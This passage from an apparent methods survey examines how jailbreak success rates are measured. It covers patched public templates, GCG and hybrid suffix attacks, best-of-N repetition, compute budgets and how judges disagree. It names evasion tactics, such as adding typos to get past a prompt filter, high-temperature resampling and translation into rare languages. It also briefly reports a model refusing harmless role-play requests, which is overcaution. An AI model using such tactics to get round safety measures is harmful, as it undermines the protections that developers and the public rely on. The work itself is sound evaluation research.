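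**Patching.** Developers read the public collections as well, and this biases a comparison against hand-crafted attacks. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Templates from the large groups | Obscure prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

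The model was no stricter with plain questions in November than in March, so general caution can't explain the collapse. It also refused simple arithmetic placed inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard aimed at the prompts themselves. It was easy to evade, since adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

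Wei and colleagues found that one of the top-voted prompts on JailbreakChat succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Claude showed signs of training against role-play and refused even a harmless request framed that way, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

When a benchmark compares templates from 2023 with suffixes newly optimised on the target, the templates are at a disadvantage because of their age. Old suffixes can also become less effective with age, so a fair comparison uses either published text from both families or new text from both.

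Public collections are also likely to be short of attacks that developers haven't yet seen, because some users keep their prompts secret. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

The success rate for a template doesn't account for the work of writing it. The busiest account that Shen and colleagues found spent 250 days refining and sharing 36 prompts, but a benchmark that uses one of them records a single attempt per request. Hand-crafted attacks therefore appear to take little effort compared with GCG, whose 256,000 loss evaluations are easy to count. *Constitutional Classifiers++* is unusual in asking participants for their development time, although the figures are self-reported.

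Whether leaving out the drafts matters depends on the question. Someone who copies a template from a website spends almost no effort, so the drafts don't matter when measuring that attacker's effort. A study of how hard it is to find a new attack has to count them. It also helps to compare a template with a universal suffix, because the effort of making either can be spread over many requests, and to compare a suffix optimised for one request with a person's work on that same request.

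Both bounty schemes described above reward a single strategy that works on every question. A prompt that gets an excellent answer to one question but fails on the rest earns little or nothing, so their results probably understate what a skilled person could do on a single question.

### Hybrid attacks and the problem of classifying them

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduced the hybrid attack that Chu and colleagues label LAA. The attack dates from 2024 and its targets are now old, but it shows how the classification of an attack can determine the result of a comparison.

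The hand-written template sets rules for the model's answer. The random search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time in a 25-token suffix to make an agreeable first word more likely. It runs for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts, and never computes a gradient. For difficult requests, the search can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer.

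The paper used 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the maximum score. It took the GCG figures below from earlier studies.

| Target model | Template alone | Template, search and self-transfer | GCG, from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | 100% | 38% (different requests and judge) |
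| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | none quoted |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | none quoted |
| GPT-4o, with a template written for it | 72% | 100% | none quoted |

On Llama-2-Chat-7B, which family of attacks does better depends on how the hybrid is classified. Leaving it out puts the gradient-based attack ahead, 54% to 0%. Counting it as hand-crafted, because a person wrote the template, puts the hand-crafted family ahead, 100% to 54%. Grouping it with GCG under a heading such as "optimisation" puts automated search ahead, 100% to 0%. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the template alone reached 100%.

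Published studies classify attacks differently. Chu and colleagues put LAA and AutoDAN in a "heuristic-based" category because both alter prompts by heuristic optimisation, LAA through random search and AutoDAN through a genetic algorithm. LAA was the most effective of their 17 methods, averaging 85% across eight models. NIST's "optimization-based" category can include searches that don't use gradients, so the same result could count there as a success for optimisation.

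Even the hand-written half is hard to classify, because people wrote the text but used a numerical score to help decide what to keep. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the template's rules one by one, checking how each affected the probability of an agreeable first word on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The template's perfect result on GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore comes from the same model they used to develop it.

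How much the template and the search each contribute to a hybrid attack varies with the target. On the Llama models, the template achieved nothing until the search began, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif attributed most of their hybrid's success to the template. A hybrid attack therefore needs its own row in a results table.

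## Setting the question, the access and the number of attempts

Results listed in separate rows for each attack are not necessarily comparable. One published comparison on Llama 2 13B lists a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for a rival attack. Both figures may be correct, but GCG's is based on one answer per request and the rival's on the best of 392.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate how future patients would fare. But if the 65% is a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the two can't be meaningfully compared, however many patients took part. No reasonable trial would be designed this way, but Chouldechova and colleagues often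 find the same mistake in jailbreak research.

An ASR is also an estimate of something beyond the test itself. Three choices determine what it estimates:

- The success criteria, $s$, define which answers count as harmful. The judge is only an imperfect way of applying them.
- The distribution of requests, $\mathcal{D}$, is the wider set of harmful requests that the test requests are meant to represent.
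- The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover everything else about the attack, including the attacker's access, the model used to develop the attack, and the number of attempts.

For an attack with one attempt, the ASR estimates the probability that the answer $R$ to a request $P$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ meets the criteria:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(R; P) = 1 \,\right], \quad \text{with } R \text{ produced under } \mathcal{C}.$$

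Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions. The quantities they are meant to measure must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A test can be invalid before anyone runs an attack, because its requests may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests based on the usage policies of large providers, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One request in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time, and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. A high ASR in that category is little evidence of how safe the model is or how well the attack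 works, since there was often no refusal to overcome.

### A searched suffix against a fixed template

Many benchmarks run GCG on the target to produce a new suffix for each request, and compare it with a template tried once. The comparison looks fair because both attacks use the same requests and judge, and both get one final answer from the target.

The conditions are still very different. GCG had access to the target's weights, while whoever wrote the template probably used a chat window, possibly with a different model. GCG optimized its suffix for one request, but the template has to work on any request. GCG also tested many thousands of candidates before returning one suffix, and the template's earlier drafts are not in the data.

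The comparison does have a use. A developer about to publish a model's weights may want to know whether someone with a graphics processor could do more damage than someone pasting in an old prompt. But the result can't show that gradient search is a better way of finding jailbreaks than human writing, because the two sides differ in access and effort as well as in method. Other questions need other pairings:

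| Question | Gradient-based attack | Hand-crafted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which reusable text works on new requests? | A universal suffix, optimised on other requests | A template, chosen using other requests |
| Which approach gets an answer to one particular request? | A suffix optimised for that request | A person who can revise the prompt for that request |
| What can someone do without the target's weights? | A suffix transferred from a source model | A template or a person, with the same number of answers from the target |

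Picking the best of ten templates or ten universal suffixes on the test requests rewards luck, so choosing them on other requests matters.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose each answer to a request has a probability $p$ of being a success, and the answers are independent. One answer fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ answers all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

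$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 90 answers | 392 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More attempts raise an attack's success rate even if the prompt doesn't improve. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds on about 60% of requests with 90 answers, which is PAIR's maximum number of prompts per request, and on about 98% with 392 answers.

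This is why a results table needs a label showing whether success is counted per answer or per request and, if per request, how many answers each request received. A best-of-$K$ rate is the success rate per request when each request receives $K$ answers.

An average success rate for one number of attempts isn't enough to calculate the rate for another, because requests differ in difficulty. For example, two attacks might each succeed on 1% of answers over 100 requests. One has a 1% chance per answer on every request, while the other always works on one request and never on the other 99. With 90 answers per request, the first attack succeeds at least once on about 60% of requests, and the second still succeeds on only 1%.

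A tester who keeps every answer can avoid the assumption of equal difficulty. If $M$ stored answers to a request include $k$ successes, then the chance that $N$ of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

If two of the ten stored answers to a request are successful, the chance of at least one success with a budget of three is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this chance over all requests to get the best-of-$N$ rate for every budget up to $M$ from a single set of answers.

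That paper also warns that the attempts must differ, which requires either varying the prompt or having a target or defences that behave randomly. If a model always picks its most probable next token, sending it the same template 50 times amounts to one attempt. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and some may remain even at zero, which is supposed to remove it. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

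### The best of 392 answers

The comparison of 31% with 89% comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token. Huang and colleagues collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model chose the most promising answer, and the judge ruled on it. They ran GCG for 500 steps and collected one answer, using the last suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced.

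They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B, about 20% of single answers succeeded under every setting except the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above, and 49 tries are enough to turn a small chance into a likely success. The effect was less clear on the 7B model, where the single-answer rate also rose with temperature.

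An attack that uses many attempts should have to beat plain repetition of the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 answers succeeded for 83% of the requests. With about 50 tries per request, the best of Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, because the judges were different, a temperature of 2.0 is very high, and many of the requests were mild. Still, the experiment is a reason to assume that an elaborate attack does no better than repetition until a test shows otherwise.

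### Two experiments on the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues ran similar tests under more ordinary conditions. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. Their three judges often disagreed. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

The attacks differed widely in how much searching they did and how many answers they could get from the target. GCG ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates in each, or 128,000 loss evaluations, half the number in the original setup. It then got one answer from the target. DeepInception, a science-fiction template, also got one answer but involved no search. PAIR could collect up to nine answers for each request. The rewriting attack, in which the target model rephrases the request, could collect up to 25, from five searches of up to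 five rounds each.

In the original setup on Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed DeepInception five answers per request and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds.

| Attack on Vicuna | Original allowance | Score | Revised allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Five searches, up to 25 answers | 64% | One search, up to 5 answers | 16% |
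| DeepInception | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |

Rewriting's lead of 32 percentage points turned into a 50-point lead for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because rewriting lost starting points as well as answers, its calls to rephrase and check prompts still used extra computation, and they did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the scores vary.

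By the attempts formula, five independent searches with a 16% chance each would succeed about 58% of the time, which is close to the 64% that rewriting scored with five searches. Most of its original lead may therefore have come from having five chances. For DeepInception, five independent answers at 32% each would give 85%, but the observed rate was 66%. This shortfall would be expected if the template works easily on some requests and hardly ever on others.

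In the other experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B with no attack, 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. One answer per request had produced no successes. With 100 answers, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, while none of the eight attacks in the main benchmark scored above 30% on this model with the same judge. For the 100-answer test, two judges that were more lenient gave figures of 80% and 100%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%.

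These results do not conflict with the zero from the single-answer test. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per answer would be enough for half the requests to succeed at least once in 100 answers. A test with one answer to each of 50 requests would then find no successes about 70% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers, the tester should send the plain request five times as well as once. The difference between the attack and the five plain attempts shows how much the changed wording contributes. They also note that more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, it would count an attack as successful on about 40% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if none of the answers was harmful.

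### Ways of matching effort

Counting the target's answers is simple and suits attacks on a deployed model, where every prompt may cost money or attract attention. But it leaves out everything that happens before the prompt is sent, which is when GCG does nearly all its computation.

**Computation.** Researchers can count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses total FLOPs to compare GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and other attacks, because the count does not depend on the hardware. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, worked out how many extra answers of 256 tokens an attacker could generate for the price of one search step:

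| Attack | Answers for the price of one step |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues | 322 |

At this rate, 250 steps of GCG take as much computation as generating about 23,000 answers. A tester who counts only answers, not computation, would treat a template tried once and a GCG suffix tried once as equal despite this difference.

GCG also divides its computation poorly between searching for a prompt and sampling answers. With the default settings, generating the single answer uses less than 0.01% of the computation. Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four models with 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step and sampled many answers to each. For the same total computation, shifting some of it from searching to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

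Sampling more answers per request also changed which model looked safer. With one answer per request, 250 steps of GCG succeeded on 37% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 20% for Gemma 3 1B. With 50 answers, the rates were 79% and 87%. Gemma usually refuses but occasionally gives a very harmful answer, which a single-answer test tends to miss.

Beyer and colleagues tested repeating each request without a suffix on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate was 46% with 50 answers per request and 65% with 1,000. Adding a GCG suffix raised the 50-answer rate to 79%, so the suffix helped. But the search for it used about 23 times as much compute as the 1,000 plain answers, and nobody knows how high the rate would have gone if repetition had used the same amount. Another part of the study gives better evidence for GCG. It compared prompts from later steps of each attack with the prompt from the first step,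 using the same number of answers for each. GCG's prompts consistently improved, PAIR's improved less, and the other attacks seemed to gain mainly from having more tries.

Some researchers set the number of attempts from the start according to a compute budget. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) tests a white-box method that interferes with the model's internal calculations, and gives each prompt-based attack as many attempts as fit within that method's compute budget for the request. It also reports average FLOPs per successful attack. This average needs to be reported with the ASR, because it can be low for an attack that succeeds only on easy requests.

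Two searches with equal computation can still differ in quality, as the agent-written algorithms in *Claudini* showed by beating published ones.

In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, a 2026 paper for a Brazilian security conference, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how much money each one cost. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to draw the model's attention to the suffix. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written templates and has a language model alter them. PAPILLON has a language model write templates from scratch, tailored to each request. Each attack had 500 iterations for each of 18 HarmBench requests, and the same classifier judged the answers.

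| | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken | 1 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Running time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Prompts sent to the target during the attack | none counted | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Fees for the helper model | none | $0.47 | $2.70 |

Martignago and colleagues conclude that gradient-based suffix search is not the most suitable approach for practical testing. Their conclusion has some support, since AttnGCG took the longest and needed up to 42 gigabytes of graphics memory. But the attacks made different numbers of attempts, even though they ran for the same number of iterations. An iteration of AttnGCG is one search step, and the attack sent only its finished suffix to the target. An iteration of GPTFuzzer is a new template, which the program tried on all 18 requests, so it made 500 attempts at each request. The study therefore compares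 one attempt per request with 500, much as Huang and colleagues compared one with 392. With 500 attempts, a 0.36% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 15 out of 18.

The fees are also incomplete, because they cover only the commercial helper model that altered the templates. All three attacks ran on the researchers' own graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the totals would be about $13 for AttnGCG, $7 for GPTFuzzer and $14 for PAPILLON. GPTFuzzer would still be the cheapest, and by far the cheapest per broken request. PAPILLON's fees were higher than GPTFuzzer's because it needed a new template from the helper model for each request, whereas GPTFuzzer spread the cost of each template over all 18 requests.

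The cost table assigns no cost to GPTFuzzer's 25 starting templates, although people had to write them. Martignago and colleagues describe manual testing as slow, costly and hard to reproduce, but they didn't measure it. Human hours and FLOPs have no natural common unit, but they can be compared in money if the tester records the hours and applies a wage. In that case, the time an engineer spends getting GCG to run on a new model should be counted too.

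The right measure of an attack's budget depends on what limits the attacker. Someone attacking a commercial service will probably run out of accounts or patience before computation, so the number of answers matters most. For a model that anyone can download, answers are easy to get, so computation or money is the better measure. A graph of success against budget is more informative than either figure alone because it shows where one attack overtakes another.

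### Choice of settings

Most attacks also have settings that the researcher must choose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with three different instructions for the attacker model and one, two or three rounds of revision, which makes nine configurations. On Mistral-7B, with 100 HarmBench requests, the best configuration scored 69% and the average was 39.7%. Counting every request that at least one configuration broke gave 88%. They propose reporting that last figure, which they call union coverage, along with a measure of how far the best result exceeds the average:

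$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}} = \frac{69 - 39.7}{69} \approx 0.42.$$

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is zero when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when only one works. It was much higher for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code. Across 36 configurations on Mistral-7B, the best scored 81% and the average was 16%, but each of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one configuration.

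These numbers are a good reason to distrust a single headline figure, particularly when a paper tunes its own attack and runs its rivals on default settings. The term "Top-1" is also used in two ways. Chu and colleagues use it for the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks, which corresponds to the 88%. The GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the score of the single best template, which corresponds to the 69%.

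Maple and colleagues also argue that the configurations are complementary, meaning that they break different requests. Their data on PAIR don't establish this. With three rounds, the three instructions scored 53%, 55% and 69%. At least one of three independent attempts with those chances would succeed 93% of the time, more than the 88% observed, so the gain could come from having three tries. Running the best configuration three times would have been a useful control. The average also depends on which configurations the researchers include, and most of those for bijection learning barely worked.

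These experiments did not include GCG, but Maple and colleagues expect similar effects because its results depend on the suffix length, the number of steps and the random seed. A fair comparison would give both families of attack the same opportunity for tuning, on requests that are not in the final test.

### Random variation between runs

A best-of-$K$ rate counts an attack as successful if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. Monteuuis and colleagues measured consistent success instead. They tested PAIR, TAP and two other gradient-free attacks on five open models, and counted a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

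Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the decline, so the decline came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same response. A tester can remove this noise without extra work. The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, with PAIR ahead of TAP. This supports using such results to rank attacks, but gives less support for comparing percentages from different papers.

Changing the random seed usually shifted the attacks' results by up to 20 percentage points, and in one case by 50. Part of this spread arose because the test set had only ten requests, so one changed result shifts the score by ten points. Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds. They did not test GCG, and they warn that its randomness may follow a different pattern because it searches for a suffix instead of sampling from the target.

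### Sampling error

Even with perfectly matched attacks, a test on 50 requests gives a rough estimate. In the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 17 of 50 requests with Vicuna, or 34%. The Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues recommend because it still works near 0% and 100%, gives a range for the underlying rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests, its limits are

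$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.34$ and $n = 50$, the centre is 0.351 and the margin is 0.127, so the range runs from about 22% to 48%. PAIR also scored 34% on Vicuna and DeepInception scored 32%, and a test of this size can't separate the three. Narrowing the margin to five points would take roughly 350 requests.

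A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which requests were tested. In the Brazilian comparison, the intervals are 1% to 26% for AttnGCG and 61% to 94% for GPTFuzzer, so that kind of chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 18 requests. Testing more requests would not fix the mismatch between one attempt and 500.

The $n$ in the formula should be the number of requests. Monteuuis and colleagues count each combination of request and seed as a separate trial, so 1,000 requests with five seeds become 5,000 trials. But runs on the same request tend to have the same outcome, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow for a claim about new requests.

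When two attacks are tested on the same requests, a paired comparison is more sensitive than two separate confidence intervals. Suppose one attack succeeds on 17 of 50 requests and another succeeds on 25. If the 25 include all of the 17, the attacks differ on eight requests, and the second attack wins all eight. Two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If the attacks have only five successes in common, they differ on 32 requests, which split 20 to 12, and two equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The success rates are 34% and 50% in both cases, so readers can tell the cases apart only if the researchers publish the result for each request.

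## Judging whether the model gave harmful help

A judge decides which answers count as successes in these calculations, and two judges can rank the attacks differently after marking the same answers. The comparison between gradient-based and hand-crafted attacks therefore depends on what the judge counts as success and on whether it makes the same mistakes with both.

### Refusal phrases

The cheapest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It always gives the same verdict on the same answer. However, it only checks for these phrases, so it counts gibberish or an answer to a different question as a success. It can also count an attack as failed when the model apologises and then helps anyway.

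A model can answer a harmful request yet give little real help, as *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed. In 2023, Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked for 43% of the requests they tried on GPT-4, and had quoted the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the complete answers, most were vacuous or incoherent.

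They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 attacks, and compared the ratings with automatic judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than people did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank attacks higher when people ranked them lower.

Checking an answer for refusal phrases can't show whether the attack made the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so it didn't need an attack to comply. The attacks that most often got safety-trained models to comply tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers.

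### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to return a verdict or a risk score. The one most often used in jailbreak research comes with HarmBench. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B that takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the attacked model's answer, and classifies whether the answer is an example of that behaviour. Researchers can run it on their own hardware, and its weights don't change, so others can reproduce the verdicts. In the test by Souly and colleagues, it was almost unbiased (0.01 too high on average), and its ranking of attacks had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking.

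Content moderation classifiers are less suited to judging whether an answer gave harmful help. They detect toxic content, but an answer can be toxic without fulfilling the request, or fulfil it in neutral language. OpenAI's moderation service scored the same answers 0.16 too low.

A classifier trained only on ordinary harmful answers may do badly on an answer written as a screenplay or in code.

### Rubrics and the StrongREJECT score

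A general-purpose language model can also mark answers against written criteria, known as a rubric. In StrongREJECT, the rubric of Souly and colleagues, the judge model receives the original request and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and gives three marks. The first, $r$, is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if not. The other two, $s$ and $c$, rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. The score is

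$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a letter to someone's employer that makes false accusations. A complete letter that describes particular incidents but reads a little stiffly gets 5 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, so it scores (5 + 4 − 2)/8, or 0.875. A short letter of vague complaints gets 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, so it scores 0.375. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other marks.

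Researchers who need a yes-or-no verdict usually count a score above 0.5 as a success, so the formula for the score can change the verdict. Two marks of 3 give exactly 0.5, which counts as a failure. Averaging the marks and dividing by five, without first subtracting the minimum mark, would give 0.6, which counts as a success.

Compared with human ratings, the rubric had a bias of 0.01 and a rank correlation of 0.85. But the 17 attacks in that test came mainly from social media, prompt-sharing sites and earlier studies of hand-written attacks and translations, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the rubric judges answers to prompts with adversarial suffixes. The rubric also measures whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct.

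Changing the rubric may not change the verdicts much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as judges and found that they mostly applied their built-in standard of what is unsafe, even when the prompt gave a different definition. A developer who writes its own policy into the rubric therefore needs to check that the judge follows it.

### People

Studies usually check automatic judges against human labels. People agree well on a simple yes-or-no question. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 prompts and answers with 95% agreement, and GPT-4 matched their majority vote on 88%. The researchers nonetheless chose Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, as their judge because it wrongly flagged the fewest harmless answers.

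Reviewers agree less on more specific questions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine reviewers marked the same 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules, but 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on how much it would help someone do it.

Labellers can also disagree because researchers have given them different definitions of harmful help. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial help with disclaimers, and even instructions that would fail in practice, as harmful. For *JailMeter*, a judge discussed below, an answer had to be complete and on topic to count. The same half-finished answer would therefore get different labels in the two datasets, even if all the labellers applied their definitions correctly.

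Human ratings can be affordable for a small comparison. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500, or about $1.80 per answer for five ratings. They chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, which made the answers easy to rate. Answers about advanced chemistry or biology need expert raters, who cost more.

### One benchmark, three rankings

The benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, which tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each, shows how much the choice of judge matters. It used three judges:

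- a list of refusal phrases;
- a classifier trained on pairs of answers, in which people had marked the one they preferred for being helpful and harmless;
- Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, marking answers with the StrongREJECT rubric.

These are the success rates averaged over the three target models:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
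| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Most comparisons between rows are unreliable because the attacks had different numbers of attempts. GCG and the DeepInception template are a partial exception because each got one final answer per request, so all three judges marked the same 150 answers from each attack. With the phrase list, the two attacks tie at 99 successes. With the classifier, GCG leads by 32 to 0, and with the rubric, the template leads by 56 to 40. Depending on the judge they chose, researchers could report a tie between the families or a win for either, and still describe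 that judge's results accurately.

Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so there is no way to know which judge was right. The classifier's zero for the template looks suspicious. Either none of the 150 science-fiction answers contained harmful help, or the classifier couldn't recognise it in fiction. But the rubric judge's results were also odd. With the persuasive prompts on Vicuna, it gave full marks to all 50 requests, while the classifier counted 18% of them as successes. The rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, had also written those prompts, so it was not independent of the attack. Its average scores were nearly the same as its success rates, so almost every answer must have scored close to 0 or close to 1, and a scale designed to measure partial help was in effect a yes-or-no measure.

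The template's lead over GCG under the rubric also varies by model. The template leads by 30% to 18% on Llama 2 and by 50% to 28% on Qwen3, but GCG is ahead by one request on Vicuna. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, five people could have rated all 300 answers for about $550, which would have been more conclusive than adding another automatic judge.

The scoring methods disagree most about the translation attack, which puts each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translates the answers back into English. It ranks first under the phrase list and the classifier and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection step had picked, and 31 of them neither refused nor helped. These answers only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

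### Errors that affect one family more

If a judge made the same errors on every answer, its success rates would be wrong but its ranking of attacks could still be right. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successful answers. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of successful answers that the judge passes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of unsuccessful ones that it passes. The observed rate is then

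$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

With the same TPR and FPR for two attacks, the better attack also has the higher observed rate, provided the judge passes successful answers more often than unsuccessful ones. This can break down when the rates differ between attacks. The figures below are invented to show how:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
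| Suffix | 20% | 90% | 20% | 34% |
| Role-play template | 35% | 60% | 5% | 24% |

In this case the template is the better attack, but the suffix scores higher. The judge counts many empty answers to the suffix attack as successes and misses much of the harmful content in the template's role-play answers.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. A GCG suffix can make a model agree to a request and then give nothing useful, and a judge that gives too much weight to willingness may count the answer as harmful help.

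Stories can hide harmful content from a classifier. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in a storytelling style, which made almost no difference to human judgments. But the share of harmful answers missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, and by 20 and 12 points for two other safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The storytelling result is consistent with the classifier's zero for DeepInception, although Nguyen and colleagues used a different classifier.

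Role-play can also make an empty answer look dangerous. In an example from Souly and colleagues, the model laughs like a villain, swears, agrees to the request and then only repeats fragments of it. OpenAI's moderation service and a GPT-4 judge both rated the answer as fully jailbroken, while StrongREJECT gave it zero. In *Know Thy Judge*, the storytelling style similarly added 6 percentage points to the share of harmless answers that Llama Guard wrongly flagged.

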